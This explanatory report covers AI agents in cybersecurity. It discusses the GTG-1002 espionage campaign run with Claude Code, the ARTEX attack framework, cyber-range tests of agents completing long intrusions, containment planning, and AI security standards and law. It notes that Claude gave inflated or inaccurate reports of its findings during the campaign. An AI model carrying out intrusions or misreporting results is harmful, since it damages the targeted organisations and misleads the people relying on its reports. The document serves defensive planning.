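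Ordinary software should limit what an AI agent can do. It might let the agent isolate at most five computers an hour, and require a person's approval for any action on a list of essential systems. However, these limits would stop the agent from responding fully to a real attack on fifty computers, so somebody must be available to raise them.

### Early access for trusted defenders

Developers train many models to refuse requests that look like attacks. These refusals hinder defenders, because confirming a flaw means writing an input that exploits it. Hugging Face's investigators ran into such refusals.

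Some developers therefore run access programmes for vetted defenders. The developer checks who the applicants are and what they plan to do, then gives them a more capable model before its general release, or a version that refuses fewer security requests. The developer can monitor their use and withdraw access from anyone who breaks the rules.

The main argument for early access is that defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. A head start of even a few weeks could help, because defenders have many flaws to fix and attackers need only one they can exploit. Wider access also means defenders don't have to choose between a weaker model and one that refuses to help.

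But a head start helps defenders only if they can fix flaws as fast as they find them. Suppose a programme uncovers 300 serious flaws and the maintainers can fix 20 a week. After a four-week head start, 220 known flaws would remain. The list of those flaws would be worth stealing, and each new participant is another place it could leak from. Outsiders have already gained access to one restricted model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

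A developer that vets applicants can confirm that they work for a real security company, but not that every employee there is honest or that nobody will steal an employee's password. Strict vetting also favours large companies that have lawyers and security certifications. A volunteer who maintains a small program used by thousands of businesses may have neither, although helping that volunteer could protect more people than helping a large company.

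Developers can't preserve a head start indefinitely, because attackers may eventually get similar abilities from models with publicly available weights. This equally weakens the case for restricting access and the case for excluding defenders.

These programmes seem worthwhile if they include maintainers of widely used software and pay for more than access to the model. The teams in DARPA's competition received computing power as well as language model credits, but Chin and colleagues still found the teams' systems hard to reuse. Maintainers would also need tools that run on an ordinary computer, and experts to review patches. Developers could judge a programme by how many correct patches reach users, because judging it by the number of flaws found would reward creating a backlog.

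## Countering attacks carried out with AI

Attackers can use many of the same models as defenders, and the *Thwart* column in NIST's profile addresses this threat. Megas and colleagues expect AI-enabled attacks to be faster, larger in scale, easier to launch and more adaptable than other attacks. Cases from 2025 and 2026 best support the claim about scale. There is less evidence on ease and adaptability, partly because defenders rarely see how an attacker worked. Megas and colleagues also expect many AI-enabled attacks to go undetected for now, so the known cases may be the ones that were easier to detect.

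### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it had detected two months earlier. It called the attackers GTG-1002 and was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored them. They used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

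Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which slowed them down.

Security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders search for the same intruder, so outsiders couldn't verify its claims. It also didn't explain how it measured the 80% to 90%. If it counted actions, a thousand automated scans would outweigh one human decision about which company to attack. Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

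Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence and benefits when people take such attacks seriously, but it also admitted that criminals had misused its product. The report is good evidence that an agent can do much of the routine work in a real intrusion, but the percentage is too vague to use in planning.

### Tools that anyone can download

GTG-1002 had to build its own system around Claude Code, but by autumn 2026 attackers could download a ready-made one. US agencies use the term agentic offensive framework (AOF) for software that uses AI agents to run cyberattacks or penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses). The best-known AOF, ARTEX, appeared in the summer of 2026 as a free penetration testing tool. It has no model of its own and connects to an outside one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek.

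The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial edition still circulate. Shivam reports in *ARTEX explained* that the security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted the tool's control panel. This count measures how far ARTEX has spread but not how many people use it for crime, since security teams can run it too.

The most quoted figure on attack speed comes from an FBI warning of 13 November. The bureau said that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access, such as an administrator's account, in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* points out that this describes the fastest cases, not the average. A company should plan for intrusions that take three hours,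 but the figure doesn't show how much faster attacks have become.

There is more evidence about scale. The table uses figures from iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

| Attackers using ARTEX | Targets | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, a China-aligned group, through the software supplier ConnectWise | More than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 systems | At least 162 compromised |
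| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |
| A South Korean gang | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen, mostly with ARTEX |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker, who also used Claude Code | Three South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |

The known success rates in the first two campaigns are only about 7% and 4%. But with automation, trying another target takes little extra effort, so a low rate can still produce many victims. Storm-0940 had at least 162, while a careful team that broke into half of 50 chosen targets would have 25. This comparison somewhat favors ARTEX over its rivals, because Storm-0940 attacked through a supplier that all its targets shared, which would have helped it with any tool.

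The FBI wrote that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks. A year earlier, the bureau's Brett Leatherman warned that AI was helping mid-tier criminals approach the abilities of states, according to FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025). The UK's NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools would enable more groups to break into systems.

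The cases in the table support this only partly. Two of the groups were probably skilled before they used ARTEX, and the South Korean banks lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, not technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. Attackers may therefore need less knowledge of each technique but still have to organise the agents well, although ARTEX does some of that organising. The sample excludes anyone Anthropic failed to catch and ends before ARTEX appeared.

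### Simulated networks and real ones

The claim that AI attacks adapt is hard to test by investigating an intrusion. An investigator can see that the intruder tried one route and then another, but a person could have chosen to switch. Tests on a cyber range, a practice network for attack exercises, remove this uncertainty because the testers know that an agent made every decision.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a simulated company network. The full attack took 32 steps, and an agent had to use what it learned at one step to choose the next. With the same computing budget, the oldest model completed an average of 1.7 steps and the newest completed 9.8. With ten times the budget, the best single attempt reached 22 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about six hours. Agents did much worse on a simulated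 industrial control system. In April 2026, AISI reported that a newer model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps on the company network in three of ten attempts.

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* calls this rapid progress on "realistic attack scenarios". But the ranges were simulations without some of the main obstacles in a real network. They had no defenders or the usual defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The designers had also made sure that a complete attack route existed. The results are strong evidence that agents can plan and persist through a long attack, but they don't show that the same agents would beat a company that is watching its systems.

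PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* describes accounts from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the NCSC of agents that adapt when they meet resistance in real attacks, sometimes within minutes. It's unclear how often adapting turned a failed attack into a successful one. For now, the agents tend to give up stealth for speed, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), so an agent that tries many routes in quick succession may reveal itself. This may not last, since a patient attacker could tell the agents to slow down.

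### Thirteen days without a patch

Suppose the maker of the purchasing company's accounting program announces a serious flaw and releases a patch on the same day. One day later, somebody has a working exploit, meaning a way to use the flaw in an attack. The company takes 14 days to test and install the patch, so the program is exposed for 13 days:

exposure = time to patch − time until an exploit appears = 14 − 1 = 13 days

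If attackers had needed ten days to produce the exploit, the program would have been exposed for only four days. The faster exploit more than triples the exposure, even though the company patches just as quickly. If the company halved its patching time to seven days, the program would still be exposed for six days.

Attacking at scale makes each of those days more dangerous. If there is a 1% chance per day that somebody uses the exploit against this company, the chance over 13 days is about 12% (1 − 0.99¹³). If cheap agents raise the daily chance to 10%, it is about 75%. The daily figures are invented and the calculation assumes that each day is independent, but the example shows why a small company can no longer assume that attackers will be busy elsewhere. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems similarly argues in Help Net Security's article that skilled attackers used to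 be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, whereas agents can examine everybody's forgotten websites and old connections.

The company needs controls that protect it until it installs the patch. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) advises organisations that can't patch promptly to consider removing the system or using compensating controls (other safeguards that reduce the risk in the meantime). The NCSC's advice of 24 November adds several more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The table applies some of these controls to the accounting program.

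| Control | How it helps during the 13 days | What it doesn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Let only staff and known partners reach the program | Strangers can't send anything to the flawed software | Stop an attacker who is already inside or has a partner's login |
| Divide the network into segments | An intruder in the accounting program can't go straight on to the payment service | Protect the invoices in the program itself |
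| Least privilege | The program's own account gives an intruder little access elsewhere | Keep the intruder out |
| Rate limits | Agents have to make their attempts more slowly | Stop an exploit that works on the first request |
| Tripwires, such as a fake password that no employee would use | The company gets an early warning, and the agent wastes time | Help if nobody acts on the warning |

Restricting access is the best place to start because it works even when no one knows how the exploit does. Roth recommends going further and keeping only the services, features and supplier connections that people need. A company might find, for example, that its accounting program never had to be on the public internet.

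Tripwires are well suited to current AI attack tools, which are fast but not very careful. A Cloud Security Alliance briefing warns that tripwires will have to change as the attack frameworks do.

Faster patching also won't fix the easy openings that the NCSC found AOFs mostly exploit, such as leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems. A leaked password stays useful to an attacker until someone at the company changes it. Phishing-resistant multifactor authentication helps here by using a method, such as a passkey, that won't work on a fake login page. It doesn't help with a software flaw that lets an attacker skip the login.

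### Containment approved in advance

CISA issued its alert on 30 November 2026, after responding to what it called numerous incidents involving AOFs at federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It gave no number and named no victims, as MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes. CISA's main finding is that attackers with AOFs use the same techniques and target the same flaws as before. They use AOFs to reach more organisations, try more routes into each one and move faster.

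Its recommendations are therefore familiar. Besides reducing exposure, organisations should send their logs to a separate system that an intruder can't tamper with. They should also look for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic.

Speed matters most in containment. CISA tells organisations to name the people who may carry out containment steps during an incident, and to approve and test those steps beforehand. It also tells them to rehearse their response to particular events, such as a stolen identity or an exposed key, and to practise saving evidence quickly.

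Suppose an intruder needs three hours to gain an administrator's account at the purchasing company. If the company notices after 30 minutes and spends an hour deciding whether to take the accounting program offline, it still has 90 minutes to spare. If the alert arrives at two in the morning and the only manager who can approve the shutdown wakes at six, the intruder will have finished at least an hour before then. If the manager has approved the shutdown in advance, the employee on call can act immediately.

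Testing what happens when a program is disconnected also matters, because disconnecting the accounting program, for example, might stop the payroll. Employees will hesitate to disconnect it if they know this, and may cause a second emergency if they don't.

Advance approval of defensive actions won't always be fast enough. Help Net Security describes intrusions that go from initial access to data theft within minutes. In such cases, software would have to take the first defensive step without waiting for approval, if a mistake would do little harm compared with the delay.

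### The FBI's Countershift campaign

On the day of CISA's alert, the FBI launched Countershift, a 90-day campaign to give businesses and public bodies guidance. All 55 FBI field offices are involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*. The steps below come from MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*, and the last column gives an example for the purchasing company.

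| Step | What the FBI advises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defend at machine speed | Decide who can act in an emergency, and be ready to cut off a stolen account | The employee on call may suspend any login |
| Secure machine identities | Know what each program's passwords and keys can reach, and how to disable them | A list of every key the assistant uses |
| Secure the software you trust | Check updates before installing them, and be able to remove a bad one quickly | A saved earlier version of each connector |
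| Secure and harness super intelligence | Limit what AI tools can do, require human approval for important decisions, and use AI in defence | A person approves any new supplier |
| Verify who gets access | Confirm identities, since attackers pose as applicants, employees or vendors | A call back before resetting a password |
| Operate through disruption | Plan to keep essential services running, and check systems before restoring them | A way to pay urgent bills by hand |

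Countershift covers more than AOFs. Its first step can conflict with its fourth, because a company that waits for human approval isn't defending at machine speed. The company can use the same comparison of costs to decide which steps should wait for a person. The campaign is too new for anyone to know whether it has prevented any attacks.

### Cloned voices and tailored messages

Some attackers target employees instead of software, which Megas and colleagues consider one of the leading ways that AI-enabled attacks gain a foothold. AI can imitate a person's voice or face, and it can use personal details from social media to write messages that gradually win the target's trust. Because each message takes little effort, an attacker can send every employee a tailored one instead of sending them all the same clumsy email.

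In a well-known case from early 2024, before the current tools were available, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup paid out about US$25 million after a video call with faked versions of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of the first email, but the call removed the doubt.

It is much harder to say how common such attacks are. National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that experts expect phishing to become far more effective by imitating particular executives' writing, but there are no data behind this forecast. UA.News' *FBI launches Countershift campaign against cyberattacks* relays an account of attackers who posed as executives in messages to staff at the Port of Corpus Christi in Texas. People have run that fraud for years without AI, so the case isn't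 evidence that AI helped.

Megas and colleagues recommend updated training and automated defences for email and logins. Training people to notice odd pauses or unnatural faces is likely to become outdated quickly because the fakes keep improving, so a rule that works even when the fake is perfect is safer.

The usual rule is to verify a request through a second channel. For example, a purchasing manager who gets a call in the finance director's voice, asking for an urgent payment to a new account, would hang up and call the director on the number in the company's directory. The manager has to choose the second channel herself. At Arup, the video call seemed to confirm the email, but the attackers had supplied both. A reply to the same email, or a call to a number the caller gives, may also reach the attacker. If an attacker has broken into the company's email, its chat system may not be independent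 either.

Whether an employee has to call back to verify a request should depend on what is requested, not on how suspicious it seems. The purchasing company already phones suppliers to confirm new bank details, and it could also require a call back for every password reset and every payment above a certain amount. A fixed rule also spares the employee from having to accuse the finance director of being an impostor. Phishing-resistant logins can't replace these calls, because an employee who is tricked into making a payment has logged in correctly.

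### Is good basic security enough?

Many specialists think companies should respond to attacks carried out with AI by finally doing basic security properly. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, that defensive AI can't rescue an organisation with a "broken foundation". The NCSC's annual review supports this view. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reports that none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: phishing, misuse of valid accounts, attacks on public-facing applications, or attacks on remote services.

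The review behind these figures covers the year to the end of August 2026, so it misses most of the known ARTEX attacks. CISA's alert fills part of this gap, since CISA reached the same conclusion about AOFs three months later. The figures also don't show that familiar routes are easy to close. For example, an attack on a public-facing application may use a flaw that the company hasn't had time to patch.

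Others argue that the old pace of response is now too slow. John Harmon of the security company Elastic told MeriTalk that, according to his company's research, attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Roy Katmor of Orchid Security said in Zurier's article that companies can't counter autonomous attacks just by hiring more people. Both men's companies sell products that could benefit from this argument, as does Guccione's, which sells tools for controlling access. But some of the evidence comes from defenders. The Cloud Security Alliance drew on a private briefing with more than 800 security chiefs, some of whom had already suffered AOF attacks. It found that the hardest gaps were organisational rather than technical, such as approval chains that require a human signature and purchasing processes too slow to adopt a new defence within two to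 four weeks.

The two sides are mostly discussing different stages of an attack. Multifactor authentication and restricted access reduce the number of attackers who get in, and they work equally fast against a person and an AI agent. Once an attacker is inside, the speed of the response matters more. The basics also include slow manual work, such as patching and reviewing access. The NCSC, which strongly supports the basics, accepts that finding and patching every flaw by hand can't keep pace, and wants suppliers to build software in ways that prevent whole classes of flaw.

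The purchasing company should therefore spend on the basics first, because they would have stopped many of the known attacks. Next, it should approve a few containment steps in advance, which costs almost nothing. It can wait to buy AI that responds automatically. The NCSC expects AI to eventually become the best defence against these attacks, but thinks such programmes will take time to mature.

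This order could change if attackers' models improve faster than companies can fix old weaknesses. In December 2026, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in which its technical staff wrote that progress in leading models was changing the risk for all organisations.

Neither approach is easy for a small water company with nobody watching its alerts overnight. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos told Zurier that whoever gets the call at two in the morning may also have to work out what to disconnect without cutting off the water. He and Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens want the US government to pay for monitoring that small operators can share and for regional teams that understand industrial systems. Shared monitoring would also let the government warn one operator about an attack just seen at another. But each operator would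 still have to decide in advance what the monitoring team may switch off.

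## Technical standards and legal duties

Most guidance on securing AI agents is voluntary, but contracts and regulators can require companies to follow it. The European Union has also put cybersecurity duties for AI into law, but these cover few ordinary business agents, and lawmakers have postponed many of them until at least December 2027.

### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

A technical standard becomes a legal duty most directly through a contract. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 lists security requirements for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. It isn't binding by itself, but US defence contracts require companies to follow it and report a score. In January 2021, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the correct score was −142, and the company took almost a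 year to correct its report. In 2025, it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

The purchasing company could use the same method on a smaller scale by naming a standard in its contract with the assistant's vendor. If the contract requires the vendor to meet specific provisions of a specific edition, both sides can check whether it has done so, whereas a promise to follow "industry best practice" would be hard to enforce.

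Regulators can also give voluntary documents some force. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what financial supervisors expect. In October 2024, New York's financial regulator issued guidance on how its existing cybersecurity rules apply to AI. The guidance added no requirements, but banks that ignored it would find it harder to argue that they had followed the rules.

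Published guidance can also matter in court. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Joint Guidance on AI Agent Security Carves a Path to International Standards* describes the Five Eyes guidance as a signal that governments now expect more. If a company gave an agent unrestricted access to its finances and lost a customer's money, the customer could cite the guidance's warning against broad access. The company would then have to explain why it went against that warning, although the guidance wouldn't settle the case.

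Customers may refuse to buy from suppliers that an outside body hasn't assessed, which gives suppliers a reason to seek certification. Buyers still need to check what a certificate covers. Certification to ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, shows that a vendor manages its risks systematically, but not that its AI agent can resist attacks sent by email.

### From a British code to a European standard

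The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned it into a technical specification that April, with 13 principles and 72 detailed items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. In December, ETSI adopted a revised version as a European Standard, EN 304 223. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

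ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) covers an AI system from design to disposal and assigns its principles to particular roles. The assistant's vendor is a developer, and the purchasing company is a system operator. The document uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A separate ETSI document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess conformance. The last column of the table gives examples of suitable evidence for the purchasing assistant and does not come from ETSI.

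| Provision | What it requires | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-6 | Give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and assess their risks | A list of the assistant's duties, its actual permissions, and a failed attempt to edit bank details |
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers test every system they release as part of a security assessment | A report naming the version tested and the attacks tried |
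| 5.4.2-1 | System operators log system and user actions | Records that trace a sample payment back to the manager's request |

An assessor can verify permissions and logs fairly reliably. The testing provision is weaker because it sets no pass mark. A vendor whose agent followed the instructions in one hostile email in ten could still show that it had tested the agent's security. Another provision requires systems to withstand attacks on AI but sets no required success rate. The standard also has no separate provisions for agents.

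ETSI's EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but the Estonian standards body's record of it lists no EU directive or regulation behind it. Meeting the standard therefore doesn't automatically count towards compliance with the AI Act. The standard can still spread through supply chains, because it requires companies to investigate their outside providers and recommends making sure those providers follow it too.

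### An international standard and an American initiative

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, on 14 October 2026. According to ISO27001security, a website about information security standards, it has about a page on each threat, covering what the attack is, what damage it can do, and how to detect and limit it. It is more useful to someone planning defences than to a buyer who wants proof of them, because its stated aim is to inform organisations and its advice gives an auditor little to check compliance against.

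NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, is at a much earlier stage. It is a programme for developing standards, not a standard that a company can meet. Pillsbury expected it to cover security controls, identity and permissions, testing, and ways for agents from different vendors to work together. NIST's related work on identity has so far produced ten design tenets.

The initiative relies on industry to lead the work. This should help with details such as message formats, which vendors need to agree on anyway. It is less promising for security tests, since vendors have an interest in tests that their own products pass. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) quotes Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt Labs, who said that "standards alone will not prevent abuse" and that testing with simulated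 attacks has to develop alongside them.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must guard against poisoned data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but an invoice containing malicious instructions seems to count as an input designed to cause a mistake.

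A system can be high-risk because of its purpose or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Annex III of the Act lists the purposes. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* names areas including biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services and law enforcement.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models that the EU considers capable enough to pose systemic risk. These providers must test their models against attacks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. This includes protecting the weights from theft. The duties took effect in August 2025.

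The 2026 Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed Article 15 but not Article 55. Article 15 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026.

| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 applies to systems with a purpose listed in Annex III |
| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act applies in full |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 applies to high-risk systems in regulated products |
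| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that governments had not yet set up. It also keeps an exemption for older systems. A vendor that sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting Article 15, unless it significantly changes the design.

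This exemption could matter a great deal for agents. A vendor might replace the language model behind an agent several times a year without changing the product's name or interface. The new model may respond quite differently to a hostile email, so it would make sense to count the replacement as a significant change, though vendors have an obvious reason to argue otherwise. ETSI's standard helps here because it recommends treating a major update as a new version that needs new security tests.

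### A draft standard for Article 15

The phrase "appropriate level" leaves developers unsure how much security is enough. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can recognise a standard by listing it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a developer who follows the standard has met the duties it covers.

prEN 18282, the standard intended for Article 15's cybersecurity duty, is still a draft. The public consultation ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, and CEN, one of the two standards bodies responsible, has yet to hold the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) calls for developers to identify the relevant threats and weaknesses, choose measures, test them and document the results.

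Because defences are immature, the draft lets a developer replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another one, provided it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible, since nobody has a reliable way to prevent prompt injection. But two developers could offer very different protection and both claim to conform, so the draft's effect depends heavily on how strictly an assessor judges the justification.

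The draft also gives the least space to generative models, the systems that buyers are now most likely to connect to their tools. It has about one page on threats related to these models, compared with about eleven pages of measures against poisoning, deceptive inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

In most cases, that assessor will be the developer, because the Omnibus notes that only biometric systems, among the purposes in Annex III, currently involve outside assessment bodies. The Omnibus also includes "Agentic AI" in the codes that describe an outside body's expertise. This may help identify assessors who understand agents, but it creates no new security duty.

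### Overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software that companies sell in the EU. A high-risk AI system can fall under both this act and the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that, to avoid two sets of checks, a product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The developer must still show that the system is accurate and robust, and normally follows the AI Act's assessment procedure.

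The European Commission's *Recital 77* reduces the risk that a developer could use the shortcut after checking only passwords and software updates. It requires the product's risk assessment to consider attempts by outsiders to alter how the AI system behaves. The shortcut also covers only what the developer's formal declaration demonstrates.

One part of the Cyber Resilience Act has applied since September 2026. It requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The act generally does not cover a purely online service unless it is a necessary part of a product the company sells. Two companies selling purchasing assistants with the same features could therefore have different duties if one assistant runs in a browser and the other includes a program that customers install.

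### The United States and Singapore

The US has no general federal law on the security of AI agents. Federal agencies enforce security mostly through contracts and rules for particular industries. States have gone further in some areas. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering, and to report certain serious incidents to the state.

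California's law therefore resembles Article 55 more than Article 15. It applies to a handful of developers and does little for a company whose agent has too much access to its bank account. New York's financial rules address that problem more directly because they require banks and insurers to limit access to their systems, whether the user is a person or a program.

Singapore published a governance framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions before deployment, decide which actions need human approval, and keep people accountable for what the agent does. The framework addresses the purchasing company's situation more directly than Article 15 does, but compliance is voluntary.

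### Which rules apply to the purchasing assistant?

Suppose the purchasing company is in the EU and rents its assistant from a vendor that uses another developer's model. Article 15 applies to none of the three companies, because buying office supplies isn't among the high-risk purposes in Annex III.

| Rule | Model developer | Assistant's vendor | Purchasing company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | No | No | No |
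| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, if its model poses systemic risk | No | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Only for products it sells | Yes, if it sells installable software | No |
| EU data protection law | Yes, if it handles personal data | Yes, if it handles personal data | Yes, for names and contact details in invoices |
| EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090 | Only by contract | Only by contract | Only by contract |

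The purchasing company's most certain security duty comes from data protection law, which requires suitable protection for personal data. The law's main purpose isn't to stop the company from paying false invoices. To prevent this, the company has to rely on its own controls and its contract with the vendor. The contract could require separate credentials for the assistant, access to logs and notice before a model change.

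The company's position would change if it started using the assistant to choose between freelancers applying for work. Employment is a high-risk area, and a company that repurposes a system in this way can take on the developer's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original vendor would then have to provide documentation, information about known weaknesses and technical access, unless it had clearly stated beforehand that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The purchasing company should check for such a statement before using the assistant for a new purpose.

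Developers of high-risk systems also need written agreements with the suppliers of their models, tools and components. These agreements must require suppliers to provide the information and assistance that the developer needs to comply. Free open-source tools are exempt, which is fair to volunteers but means the requirement doesn't cover many of the connectors that agents use.

### Should binding rules wait for better tests?

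The EU's experience is a good argument for waiting. The EU set a deadline before the standards were ready, then postponed it because companies faced higher costs and didn't know how to comply. Detailed rules can also require the wrong thing. If a law had made companies install prompt injection filters, many would have paid for products that adaptive attackers can usually defeat.

But standards bodies can take years to respond to new technology. Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* attributes such delays to the effort of reaching consensus, though it accepts that consensus makes standards more widely acceptable. Not everyone follows voluntary advice, either. Few OpenClaw users, for example, seem to have switched on its sandbox. Contracts also don't protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI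 ran its evaluation.

Lawmakers can set different rules for different controls. An auditor can already check whether an agent has its own account, narrow permissions and a log it can't edit. The case for requiring these controls now is strong for agents that can move money or alter important records. The controls are familiar and would remain useful even if someone solved prompt injection.

It's too early to set a legal pass mark for a model's resistance to hostile text. Developers would soon tailor their models to a fixed test, and a 1% failure rate could be harmless in one agent and disastrous in another. For now, a better rule would require developers to test their agents against attackers who adapt, and to publish the results with the number of attempts allowed. Buyers could then compare products, and standards bodies would get the data they need to set a sensible threshold later.

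Such rules should mainly bind vendors. A small company can't redesign an agent it rents, but a vendor can build separate accounts, narrow permissions and protected logs into the product for all its customers. The company would still have to decide what the agent may do, because the vendor doesn't know which of the company's employees should approve a new bank account.
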